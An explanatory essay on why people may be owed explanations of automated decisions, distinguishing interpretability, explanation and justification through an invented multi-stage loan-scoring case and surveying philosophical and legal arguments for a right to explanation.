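# Explaining automated decisions: why reasons are owed, and what can be explained when a decision has several stages

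## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer program makes, or helps to make, using data about that person. Banks use such programs to assess loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and public bodies to allocate benefits and university places. The *decision subject* is the person the decision is about. The *decision maker* is the organisation that makes the decision and is responsible for it.

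People who are refused something often ask why, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to answer them. The name goes back to a 2016 call for proposals from DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, which wanted systems that people could understand and trust. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) recount this history and find that researchers use "explanation", "justification" and related words in different senses, and that European law requires explanations without defining the term.

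### A loan refusal

Suppose that someone applies to a bank for a loan, and that the bank asks a credit agency for a score. The agency looks up how many months have passed since the applicant last missed a payment and how many times she has recently applied for credit. It then computes

score = 400 + 5 × months since the last missed payment − 20 × recent credit applications.

The bank adds 4 points to the agency's score for every 100 euros of monthly income and approves the loan if the total reaches 640. This applicant last missed a payment 12 months ago, has made 3 recent applications and earns 2,800 euros a month. The agency's score is therefore 400 + 60 − 60 = 400, and the bank's total is 400 + 112 = 512. She is 128 points short, so the bank refuses the loan.

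The case is invented, but its parts are typical. A *model* is a rule that turns facts about a case into an output, whether people wrote the rule or a program derived it from past data. Those facts are the model's *features*, here months, applications and income. The *score* is the number the model produces, and the *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes, here 640. A *stage* is one step of a decision process that takes inputs and passes on a result. The loan process is a *multi-stage decision process* because its second stage, the bank's rule, uses the result of the first, the agency's scoring. In such a process, people may be able to explain some stages but not others.

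Tajouri and colleagues distinguish decisions from recommendations, which matters when there is more than one stage. A decision allocates resources and so changes something in the world, whereas a recommendation only suggests that somebody should do so. They point out that most systems people call decision systems produce recommendations. The agency contributes 400 of the 512 points, but those points change nothing until the bank acts on them, so the bank is the decision maker.

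### What makes a process opaque

A process is *opaque* when the people concerned cannot understand it, even if it uses only very simple arithmetic. If the agency keeps its formula secret, the applicant sees only a refusal, and even the bank's clerk sees only the number 400. Publishing the formula would not make it understandable to everyone. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, observes that even logistic regression, a standard statistical method that specialists count as interpretable, takes some expertise to follow.

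Complexity is a different obstacle. Suppose the agency replaces its formula with a neural network, a model with a great many numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit past data. The agency's own engineers may then be unable to trace how a person's file led to her score. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) locates the obscurity in both the network's final prediction rule and the learning process that produced it.

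Scholars disagree about how much weight complexity deserves. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) distinguish deliberate opacity from technical opacity and argue that commentators overstate the technical kind. They reason that decision makers choose their models and so control how opaque they are, that a more explainable model often performs almost as well, and that even the owner of an inscrutable model can disclose its objectives and training data. This is a good reply to a firm whose only explanation is that its model is a black box. But it concerns public accountability, and a description of the training data would not tell the loan applicant what had counted against her.

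*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives another classification, with three kinds of opacity. "Shallow" opacity comes from power structures, and "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing. These correspond roughly to secrecy and complexity. "Deep" opacity concerns the information in the data, and how far conclusions about it hold up against new methods or additional data.

### Three questions about one refusal

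In the loan case there is no complexity to overcome. With both formulas on the table, three questions about the refusal still come apart.

*Interpretability* is the technical study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, and the degree to which people can understand this. Here, the two formulas and the applicant's figures completely specify the computation that produced the refusal. Finding the computation behind a neural network's output requires special methods, which often give approximate results.

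An *explanation* is an account of why a decision came out as it did. The formulas alone do not quite provide one, because they apply to every applicant and do not identify what mattered for this one. What mattered also depends on the comparison. Tajouri and colleagues take from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) the point that people naturally ask why one thing happened rather than another. Here, the question is why the bank refused this applicant rather than approving her. Citing her three credit applications would be misleading. They lowered her score by 60 points, but without them she would have reached 572 and the bank would still have refused her. Her income is a better candidate, although with the same agency score she would have needed 6,000 euros a month to be approved, more than twice what she earns.

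A *justification* is an account of why a decision, or the use of a system, is right or permissible. The arithmetic of a credit score doesn't explain why one application for credit should subtract as many points as four months without a missed payment add, or why the cutoff should be 640 rather than 500. Justifying those choices would require citing evidence about who repays, the bank's duties to its customers, and perhaps the law. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that the standard technical tools have the same limit, because their estimates of how much each feature contributed to an output do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. It divides explanations by function into factual, normative, actionable and institutional ones (institutional explanations name who approved the judgment and who supervises it), and holds that supplying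 one kind does not replace the others.

A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. If the agency had put a stranger's missed payment in the applicant's file, the computation would run correctly and the bank could accurately explain how it reached 512, but the refusal would be based on false information about her.

### Causes and reasons

The difference between explaining and justifying rests on an older distinction between causes and reasons. A cause of an output is whatever brings it about. A reason for a decision is a consideration that counts in favour of it, or that someone thinks does.

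Philosophers of action divide reasons further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes *normative* reasons, which favour or justify an action; *motivating* reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and acts on; and *explanatory* reasons, which explain the action but need not favour or motivate it. The prospect of reducing child obesity is a normative reason to tax sugary drinks, but ministers' motivating reason might be that they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, the explanatory reason is that he believes in it, and there is no normative reason for the killing.

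The loan case has the same structure. The 60-point deduction is a cause of the total of 512, but the formula only subtracts; it does not judge that credit applications count against anybody. The people who run the bank do have reasons. They may have set the threshold at 640 because too many borrowers below it fail to repay, or because small loans to people on modest incomes bring in little profit. Every number and every cause inside the model would be the same in both cases, so inspecting the formulas could never settle which reason the bank had. To find out, one would have to ask the people who chose the threshold or read their records.

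It is harder to say whether a model could have reasons of its own. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether a theory of explainable AI should be modelled on explanatory or motivating reasons in humans, and how a system that presumably lacks mental states could have reasons at all. We can hold the bank to account without answering these questions, because its managers chose the rule and can explain why.

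Górski applies a related distinction to automated decisions, between the *context of discovery* (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the *context of justification* (how they defend it). The parties to a case expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not an account of which neurons fired or where her mind wandered during the hearing. In his view, much technical XAI gives a credit applicant the equivalent of the account of neurons. He also compares credit agencies to expert witnesses. A court that relies on an expert cannot justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert has decided, and a bank that relies on a credit agency should not be able to justify its decision merely by saying "The agency gave you 400."

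The analogy is limited, because justifying an automated decision does not remove the need to know what produced it. If a judge's written argument is sound, it can support the ruling whatever her mood was that morning. But when a bank refuses a loan, its letter may be well argued and have no connection with the calculation behind the refusal. The applicant then learns nothing about what counted against her.

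### How Tajouri and colleagues sort the terms

Researchers use the terms for explanation inconsistently enough to cause misunderstanding. Some treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others use "interpretability" for a description of a model's internals and "explainability" for what a user receives. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls any explanation of a specific decision or group of decisions a "justification", in contrast to more general "teaching" explanations. By that definition, a bare list of the applicant's figures and points could count as a justification, though it gives her no reason to think the refusal was right.

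Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanation from justification differently. For them, an explanation recounts what actually happened in the process that led to the decision, and is meant to help the recipient understand. A justification gives reasons that are meant to show the decision is legitimate and that the affected person can find reasonable. In their example, also about a loan, the bank explains that the applicant's income is too low to cover the instalments safely. She may well ask who set the required income, and on what grounds. The bank justifies the decision when it replies that its policy protects applicants from risks they cannot bear, and that statistical models and regulatory guidelines support the figure.

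They then describe four models, each of which can serve either purpose. The technical model is based on scientific correctness, the norm-oriented model on legal or moral standards, the expressive model on motives and values, and the communicative model on an exchange of arguments between the two sides. The norm-oriented model shows most clearly why purpose matters. An explanation of this kind must report the norms that the designers actually followed, while a justification may cite a norm that nobody had in mind at the time, provided that the system complies with it.

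Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom carries a risk, because a justification can be strategic, giving reasons the recipient will accept in place of the true ones. They imagine a company that rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires nearby to support the local economy, when it actually uses the address to keep out poorer or minority candidates. Their case study of French university admissions includes a real example. Regulations forbid selecting Master's students by grades, according to research they cite, but one programme director admitted that selection was based on grades in practice. The admissions platform "justified" refusals by recording rejected candidates' level as "satisfactory" and successful candidates' level as "excellent".

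Cases like these raise doubts about their account, which judges a justification by whether the recipient comes to see the decision as legitimate. They require the recipient to reach that view through reasoned deliberation, but someone without access to the facts can deliberate carefully and still believe a plausible falsehood. It seems safer to treat a justification's soundness separately from its power to convince, since an applicant may reject a bank's sound justification out of anger or accept a bad one.

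### Why description may not be enough

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) makes the most direct argument for giving decision subjects more than descriptions. They should also get justifications, meaning accounts of the norms and values that guide a system's use. The argument starts from the psychological claim that people readily see purpose in things that seem to act purposefully, even geometric shapes moving on a screen, and take a decision system to embody the intentions of the institution behind it. People therefore ask both how an outcome came about and why it is right, and a list of feature weights does not answer the second question.

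According to Kolářová and Schmude, justifications also affect what people do next. Someone who knows an institution's aims can better judge whether to contest an unfavourable decision, and may accept it if they share those aims. Stated aims also give others a standard to hold the institution to. If an organisation claims that its algorithm is race-neutral but a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review. Kolářová and Schmude insist that governing institutions remain responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate, so that the burden of policing systems does not shift to individuals.

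Kolářová and Schmude argue that a justification should be normative, argumentative (presenting several points of view), challengeable, and relational (suited to the relation between the parties). They sketch two examples for a system that the Austrian employment service AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, until a court stopped it in 2020. One gives considerations for and against the claim that misclassification could harm jobseekers. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution gave for the system, and they add that a further sheet could describe whether the system lived up to those principles.

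They wrote a position paper and did not test the designs on jobseekers. The most concrete evidence they cite comes from a food-donation project in which the people affected helped choose the allocation algorithm's priorities, such as food access and travel time, and became more willing to accept decisions that went against them. Helping to set the rules involves much more than reading a justification of them, so the finding supports their proposal only indirectly. They also concede that a justification without a factual explanation can satisfy its reader while the system discriminates. They conclude that people need both, and the loan case supports this, since the applicant needs to know that she fell 128 points short and why the bank thinks 640 is the right cutoff.

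She can use that knowledge in two ways. *Recourse* is the ability to get a better decision in future by changing one's circumstances. She could do this by going another 26 months without a missed payment, which would bring her to 642 points if nothing else changed. *Contestation* is challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it reviewed or reversed. She might do this if the missed payment in the agency's file belonged to someone else.

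## Why might a person be owed an explanation?

The loan applicant could use an explanation to improve her chances next time or to get a mistake corrected, but its usefulness alone does not mean that the bank owes her one. She would also find it useful to see the files of approved applicants, which the bank has no duty to show her. An argument for a duty to explain has to link the explanation to something she is entitled to demand.

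Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several such links. Some are *instrumental*, based on an explanation's effects, such as helping people correct errors, while others are *intrinsic*, based on the idea that refusing to explain is a wrong in itself. To tell which kind an argument is, suppose the applicant is about to emigrate, will never borrow again and cannot appeal. If the bank still owes her an explanation, the reason cannot be anything she would do with it.

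### Knowing the rules

Much of the recent debate responds to Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may do at their own discretion. Because such limits are burdensome, they need a justification, and hers runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to act with knowledge of the rules.
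2. Opacity threatens this interest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.

She concludes that people have a right to explanation against such institutions, which they can insist on and need not request as a favour.

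Informed self-advocacy covers having a say in the rules, adjusting one's conduct to them, and holding decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this, because nobody will tell him what the charge is or how the court works. People can leave a club if they dislike its rules, but they cannot leave the criminal justice system or easily do without the goods that some private firms distribute. Vredenburgh's argument therefore covers those firms too. It also applies to decisions made without computers, like those of Kafka's court.

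Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to raise an obvious challenge to the claim that explanations do better than other information. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but no employer had complained about his behaviour since. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles job discrimination, claiming that the companies had discriminated by using the tests.

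Behm's complaint began with a friend's remark, without anyone having explained the decision to him. This suggests that people may need evidence of wrongdoing rather than an explanation, and audits can supply that evidence more easily. Vredenburgh replies by imagining people in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers, most of whom would never have complained. Some employers, for example, check credit scores because they consider them a sign of trustworthiness, which is doubtful. A rejected candidate who learns only that her credit score counted against her is unlikely to know what the employer thought it showed, let alone that the employer was probably mistaken. She needs to know why the employer considered it relevant.

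This answers the challenge, but the case also suggests that an explanation alone would not have been enough. Behm, unlike others, had a father who knew what to do with the information. Vredenburgh accepts this and extends the right to an explanation to include free help from experts and advocates, like the help caseworkers give people in a welfare system. She also warns that the case does not show that employers owe explanations for most of their decisions.

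The explanations she has in mind are general. Decision makers must outline their rules, give the main reasons for them, and say what kinds of conduct generally lead to the results the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. They need not reconstruct how a particular output arose. The bank would tell applicants that it looks at missed payments, credit applications and income, why it considers these relevant, and what tends to help people repay, but it might never mention the figure 512.

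Vredenburgh settles for this because a simple explanation may leave out too much to be useful, while only experts can follow a detailed one. Tailoring an explanation to each person would avoid both problems, but it would be costly for firms, which would have to collect extensive data about individuals and document every decision in detail. She therefore proposes combining general rules with free expert help. As evidence that general rules can suffice, she cites an Australian programme for detecting welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases.

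The Australian example works because the mistake lay in the rule. If the agency has put a stranger's missed payment in the applicant's file, the rule may be sound, and a description of it would not reveal the error. Vredenburgh partly allows for this by letting the required detail vary with the circumstances. She thinks correcting mistakes in loan applications calls for more personal explanations where people depend heavily on credit. If a decision process distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. She tolerates more abstraction in a process that distributes benefits, such as hiring, where a single employer's decision matters less.

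Other critics doubt that self-advocacy is a basic enough interest to ground a right. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, attribute this objection to Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) and to Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*. The case of the emigrating applicant supports the objection, because she has no further use for self-advocacy at this bank but could still reasonably resent a refusal that nobody will explain. Vredenburgh can reply that rights protect widely shared interests, and that a person keeps a right even when she has no use for it, just as a hermit keeps his freedom of association. That reply would preserve the applicant's right, but it would not explain her resentment.

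In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends and colleagues locate the wrong in how the decision maker treats the person. They argue that decision makers owe decision subjects *duties of consideration*, some evidential and some practical, and that using automated systems sometimes violates them. The evidential duties concern accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and the use of morally inadmissible evidence. A bank that judged the applicant by a stranger's record, or ignored a payslip she had sent, would have failed her even if she were leaving the country the next day.

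This seems a better account of her resentment. It less clearly supports telling her anything, because a bank could consider her file carefully and then stay silent. The duties most directly support a presumption against systems so opaque that the bank cannot know whether it has considered her properly.

### Trust between firms and the people they deal with

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin their argument with informed consent. A firm normally needs this consent to collect someone's data, and consent always involves an explanation, because one party agrees that another may do a certain thing, described in a certain way. So people are already owed some explanation in advance. But a firm using machine learning often cannot say in advance which data the program will rely on or what it will infer from them.

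Kim and Routledge argue that consent to such unpredictable uses is incomplete unless the firm also assures people that they can trust it with what it could not foresee. In their view, a firm's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps to give that assurance in a way nothing else does, so a right to explanation after the event helps to complete the consent. They build on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on medical consent, and they compare a firm's request for consent to a promise, since both invite trust and make whoever invites it answerable for betraying it. To trust her bank in this sense, a customer need only believe that it will follow the rules and answer for any failure to do so, not that it cares about her.

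The resulting right has two parts. The first is a right to a *remedial* explanation, which belongs to people whom a firm has harmed or wronged. Kim and Routledge's example is the Apple Card, which Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. When they asked why, customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that compensation alone would not settle such a case, because without an explanation nobody can tell what needs correcting or who should correct it, and because a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. The bank would owe an apology even to a wronged customer who was emigrating, so the reason for apologizing is not purely instrumental.

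People whom the firm has not harmed have a right to an *updating* explanation, which tells them how it has used their data since they consented. The model is surgery, where a hospital may later find that tissue it removed is useful for research, and patients should be able to veto this new use. Kim and Routledge insist that trust should change with the evidence, so a firm's customers likewise need to learn of new uses of their data to decide whether to go on trusting it.

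They show what a firm could disclose if it used the same type of formula as the agency. A *generic* explanation reports the most important weights, which in the loan case are 5 for months, −20 for credit applications and 4 for income. A *specific* explanation multiplies each weight by the applicant's own figures, giving 60, −60 and 112. They assume that the firm has rescaled the figures so that the average is zero. This matters because the unscaled 112 points make her income look like a strength, even if most applicants earn more.

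Consent supports the right only in a limited range of cases, as Kim and Routledge partly acknowledge. They say the right loses much of its justification where a decision maker does not need consent. A tax office, for example, does not ask people to agree to an assessment. Even where consent is sought, it may mean little. Someone who badly needs a loan, and finds that every bank uses the same credit agency, has little choice but to agree to its scoring. The consent argument therefore fits ordinary commerce better than government, and it is weakest where people have the least choice. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in those cases.

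Explanations are also probably not the only way to provide the assurance. Kim and Routledge themselves suggest that a trusted third party could help, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it approves medicines. Regular inspections might reassure customers about how a firm uses their data, and so achieve much of what updating explanations would. But Jamie Hansson could not have learned from an inspection what had happened to her, so the case for remedial explanations is stronger.

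Firms whose business is watching people and influencing what they buy pose a more awkward problem for Kim and Routledge. They concede that explanations cannot fundamentally solve it, but think that customers who learn what a firm has done can better adjust their trust. That reply is sensible, but it requires explanations to be able to lower trust as well as raise it.

### Being able to plan

An applicant may trust her bank and still not know what to do next. Huang and Grote observe that concern about agency, people's capacity to direct their own lives, often motivates the debate about explanation. They cite Jongepier and Keymolen's *Explanation and Agency* (2022) as an example. A related paper, *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opaque algorithms can make it harder for people to shape their lives. The most practical form of this concern is the case for recourse, and Huang and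 Grote describe two philosophical foundations for it.

One argument, from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020), is that people can plan their lives only if society is reasonably regular, understandable and open to correction. An opaque refusal undermines planning because the person cannot tell how to avoid another one. Guidance about what to change restores her ability to reach her goal by her own efforts rather than by accident. It also helps with any further plans that depend on that goal. If an applicant wants a loan for a car and the car for a job, a refusal she cannot understand upsets all three plans. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore regard recourse as a fundamental good for agency that extends over time.

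Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's *From explanation to recommendation* (2022) bases the case for explanation on the capability approach, which holds that what matters is the real options people have. In this theory, *functionings* are the things a person may value being or doing, such as having a job or an education, and *capabilities* are the substantive opportunities to achieve them. A recommendation for recourse is valuable when it gives someone such an opportunity, so she must be able to act on it, and she should have several to choose from, with different costs and timescales.

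The loan formula shows why the number of recommendations matters. The applicant could qualify by going 26 more months without a missed payment, but she has other options. If her three credit applications stop counting as recent and she makes no new ones, she regains 60 points and needs only 14 months instead of 26. Once those applications stop counting, she could also qualify by raising her income from 2,800 to 4,500 euros a month, without waiting for more points from her payment record. A letter that mentioned only the monthly income of 6,000 euros she would need today would be accurate, but it would not give her a realistic option.

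Recourse is a problematic ground for explanation because instructions can provide it without showing why the rule is right. Suppose the bank deducted points for living in a poor district. It could tell applicants that moving would improve their scores, and those who could afford to move would have recourse against a rule that nobody should have imposed. The emigrating applicant would have no claim at all. Defenders of recourse can reply that it was never meant to do everything, and Huang and Grote do treat it as a different purpose from justification or contestation. But then the argument from planning supports a claim to practical guidance, and a claim to reasons needs another ground.

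Guidance can also defeat the purpose of the rule. Huang and Grote mention the concern that people who know how a model decides can manipulate the attributes it uses, and that privileged people can do this more easily, which increases inequality. In the loan case, anyone could save 20 points by putting off a credit application, without becoming more likely to repay. Vredenburgh would avoid this by telling people what causes good outcomes, such as repayment, rather than which indicators the model uses. But general advice about repaying loans would not tell the applicant that she is 128 points short.

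### Answering for power

The explanations discussed so far are owed to the person refused, or to a firm's other customers. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), argues that those who hold power owe explanations to the whole political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Computational systems strengthen such power and concentrate it among fewer people. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about detention before trial in the United States. The head of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one understanding of fairness to another. Previously no individual could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

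Lazar holds that good aims are not normally enough to make power over others permissible. Those who wield it must also keep to proper limits and procedures, which he calls *procedural legitimacy*, and have the right to wield it, which he calls *authority* and traces to authorisation by the community. He argues that both depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful meet these standards. Nobody can determine this if the powerful cannot explain how they decide, including how their computational tools work, so the powerful owe the community explanations.

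Part of the case for publicity is instrumental, since people cannot hold anyone to account for breaches they cannot detect. Lazar also argues that social relations consist partly in how the people in them understand them. He concludes that citizens who cannot tell whether a powerful institution treats them as equals do not stand in a relation of equality with it, even if it has secretly followed every rule. This reason for explanation still applies after the applicant has left, though it concerns everyone still subject to the bank more than it concerns her.

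In *Algorithmic accountability and public reason* (2018), Binns holds that accountable decision makers must justify their systems' outputs to the people being decided about, and that the democratic ideal of *public reason* sets the standard for an acceptable justification. In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, he says that rules and decisions must be justifiable by common principles and must not depend on controversial claims that citizens might reasonably reject. A bank could meet this standard by showing that people who have recently missed payments default more often. If it deducted points from divorced applicants because its directors believed marriage to be sacred, stating that reason openly would not meet the standard.

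Lazar's examples of power include companies that judge creditworthiness, price insurance and decide what people see online, so on his account a bank is not exempt merely because it is not a government and nobody authorised it to begin with. He does exempt choices that properly belong to one person alone, such as some gifts and personal relationships, but a lender can hardly claim that exemption. Still, a small bank with many competitors has little power over any applicant, whereas an agency whose scores every bank uses has a great deal. Vredenburgh similarly argues that if the government required banks to use several scoring models, personal explanations of any one of them would matter less. In the loan case, then, the argument from power may apply more strongly to the agency than to the bank, even though the bank makes the decision.

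Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one, including on grounds of public reason. Huang and Grote group them with critics who argue that such a right demands more openness than society expects of service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice. If they are right, a stricter standard for algorithms than for people would need a special defence.

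The charge of a double standard has less force against arguments that apply to people and machines alike. Vredenburgh's argument covers human bureaucracies, and she points out that employment law, administrative procedure and other areas of law already require reasons from human decision makers. Lazar's covers power however it is exercised. The criticism does count against a demand that every decision come with its own explanation, because people live with unexplained decisions all the time. But Lazar does not need that demand. Competent members of the community might establish that a bank uses its power properly by examining its system and a sample of its decisions. In that case, however, the applicant could receive no explanation at all and the bank would still have met its obligation. (Lazar accepts that good ends can make up for a lack of legitimacy and authority, but only when they are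 overwhelmingly important. Others ask for less.)

### Why the law asks for reasons

Courts and public bodies were giving reasons for their decisions long before anyone automated them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, examine what this practice is for and identify four functions:

- **Better decisions.** Officials who must give reasons work more slowly and carefully, and avoid decisions that they could not defend.
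- **Due process.** People who know the reasons for a decision can judge whether to challenge it and prepare their arguments, and the reasons leave a record for whoever reviews the case.
- **Respect for agency.** Giving reasons treats people as capable of understanding and criticising what others do to them. It also lets the official act as a rational agent.
- **Authority.** People accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons, which also guide others and bind the decision maker in later cases.

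Due process gives the applicant an instrumental claim to an explanation, which would lapse if she had no way to challenge the refusal, while respect gives her an intrinsic one. As Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note, supreme courts explain judgments that nobody can appeal, and people can at least criticise those judgments in public. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues call improving decisions a non-instrumental purpose of explanation because it affects the decision itself. It seems more natural to call this purpose instrumental, since the reasons are valuable for the better decisions they produce. Unlike due process, it does not depend on what the applicant does with the reasons. A bank that expects to have to give reasons may treat her more carefully even if she never reads its letter.

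An explanation can support a bank's authority by making an applicant more willing to accept a refusal, but this benefit to the bank doesn't give the applicant a claim to an explanation.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations generated for end users fail to serve the first three of the functions they identify. Their central premise is that giving reasons works largely by influencing a human decision maker. A program does not become more careful because somebody will read an explanation of its output. As for due process, common techniques use a separate, simpler model to approximate the original. The result is a clue for experts to investigate, and most laypeople could not interpret it. The parties' interests also conflict, since the applicant wants to change the outcome and those who supply the explanation may have reasons to keep it vague. Finally, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues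 question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's agency, but leave the matter open.

They think that such explanations serve authority too well. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a survey of hundreds of papers, which found that research on explanations meant to show how a system works had levelled off or declined over the decades, while research on explanations meant to persuade users or increase their trust had grown sharply. They add that language models can produce convincing explanations for wrong answers, and conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

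This is a serious warning to anyone who relies on Kim and Routledge's argument, because an explanation can produce trust without giving evidence that the firm deserves it. The claim that explanations cannot improve decisions is weaker. It rests on treating the machine as the decision maker, but the organisation that uses the machine employs people who may be embarrassed to give a bad reason. If the bank had to tell every refused applicant that it deducts 20 points for each credit application, somebody there might check whether the deduction made sense. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations may affect designers and others around a model, but suppose that the effect is small and leave it for further research. Kim and Routledge give one reason to expect a larger effect, which is that developers who understand a model can better guard against overfitting, where the model learns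 quirks of past data that do not hold for new cases.

The argument about approximation also does not apply to every explanation. The statement that the applicant scored 512 and needed 640 is exact. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues criticise automatically generated explanations for laypeople, and the functions they describe remain reasons for wanting better ones. In *Lost in Translation*, the same researchers assign due process and the acknowledgement of agency to the decision subject's side, and these functions give her the strongest claim of her own to an explanation.

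### What the different grounds require

None of these grounds plausibly covers every decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light, who can reasonably expect a simple description of what happened but not a full explanation of the ticket. Someone applying online for a sport fishing licence doesn't need a full explanation either, as long as they can appeal to a person reasonably soon.

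Where an explanation is owed, what it must contain depends on why it is owed. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification* (2019), argue that its form should depend on who is justifying what to whom. Muralidharan and Savulescu, in *All you need is…. justification* (2026), go further, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust, contestation and planning better than access to an algorithm's inner workings does. This is plausible for Binns's public reason, which is itself about justification. It is harder to accept for planning, because the applicant could understand why it is right to refuse people with her record and still not know that 26 months would change the result.

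The table shows what each ground would require of the bank or the agency if it succeeded. It leaves out authority, which gives the applicant no claim of her own.

| Ground | Kind | To whom | One decision or the whole system | Before or after | Causes or justifying reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed self-advocacy | Instrumental | Everyone subject to the institution | Mainly the system, with more personal detail where stakes are high | Before, to plan and comment on rules; after, to correct mistakes | Both |
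| Trust: remedial explanation | Mainly instrumental; partly intrinsic where an apology is due | People the firm has harmed or wronged | Both | After | Mainly causes, including who was responsible |
| Trust: updating explanation | Instrumental | People whose data the firm uses | Both, in less detail for people the system has not affected | After consent, on request | Mainly causes |
| Agency and recourse | Instrumental | People facing an unfavourable decision | One decision | After it, in time for the next | Causes |
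| Legitimacy and authority of power | Both | The political community | Mainly the system | Both | Both |
| Public reason | Mainly intrinsic | Decision subjects, in terms other citizens could accept | Both | Mainly after | Justifying reasons |
| Law: better decisions | Instrumental | Anyone who may review the decision | One decision | The duty must be known before; the reasons come with the decision | Justifying reasons |
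| Law: due process | Instrumental | The decision subject and any reviewer | One decision | Before a hearing; after, for an appeal | Both |
| Law: respect for agency | Intrinsic | The decision subject | One decision | With the decision or after | Justifying reasons |

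## Would proof that a system works well make explanations unnecessary?

Most arguments for requiring explanations rest on their effects, such as fewer mistakes or better planning, so these arguments weaken if something easier to provide has the same effects. Evidence about results might do so. Patients take medicines without knowing how they work, because trials have shown how often they help and harm. Similarly, *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) ends by raising the possibility of a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10 per cent of the borrowers it gives a 10 per cent chance of default do default.

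### How testing establishes reliability

To test a model, the bank takes the records of past borrowers whose repayment history it knows and divides them into two sets. A program derives the model from the *training set*. The bank then runs the model on the *test set*, which it has held out, and counts how often the predictions differ from what the borrowers did. It has to use held-out cases because an overfitted model can do perfectly on its training data and badly on new applicants.

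According to Huang and Grote, the error on known cases (the *empirical risk*) is a reliable estimate of the error in actual use (the *true risk*) if there are enough test cases and future applicants come from the same probability distribution as those cases. More test cases make the estimate more precise. If a model makes 100 refusals in a test and 95 are right, the true rate of correct refusals could plausibly lie between about 89 and 98 per cent. With 10,000 refusals and the same proportion, the margin shrinks to less than half a percentage point either way.

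This calculation does not depend on how the model works. The bank needs only the predictions and the repayment records, and would do the same calculation for a simple formula, a neural network or a loan officer who goes by instinct. The agency could therefore have its scoring tested this way and still keep its formula secret.

But the assumptions can fail. A recession may change who defaults, or the model may have learned a coincidental pattern in the old data. Some researchers use explanation techniques to look for such problems. Huang and Grote report that others regard explanations as a sanity check and prefer cleaner data or methods that detect unfamiliar cases. A bank also sees repayments only from people it approved, so it cannot find out how many refusals were mistakes unless it lends to some people it would normally refuse.

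A test also measures only how well a system does the task its developers chose. Huang and Grote mention health care, where a model may predict patients' costs well and still misjudge their needs.

### Five wrong refusals in a hundred

Suppose that the bank overcomes these problems. For a trial period it lends to everyone, and it finds that of 100 applicants whom its rule would have refused, 95 fail to repay and 5 repay in full. When the bank goes back to applying the rule, it can expect about five of the next 100 people it refuses to be people who would have repaid. It does not know which five. If it did, it would lend to them. (Another model with the same success rate might wrongly refuse five different people.)

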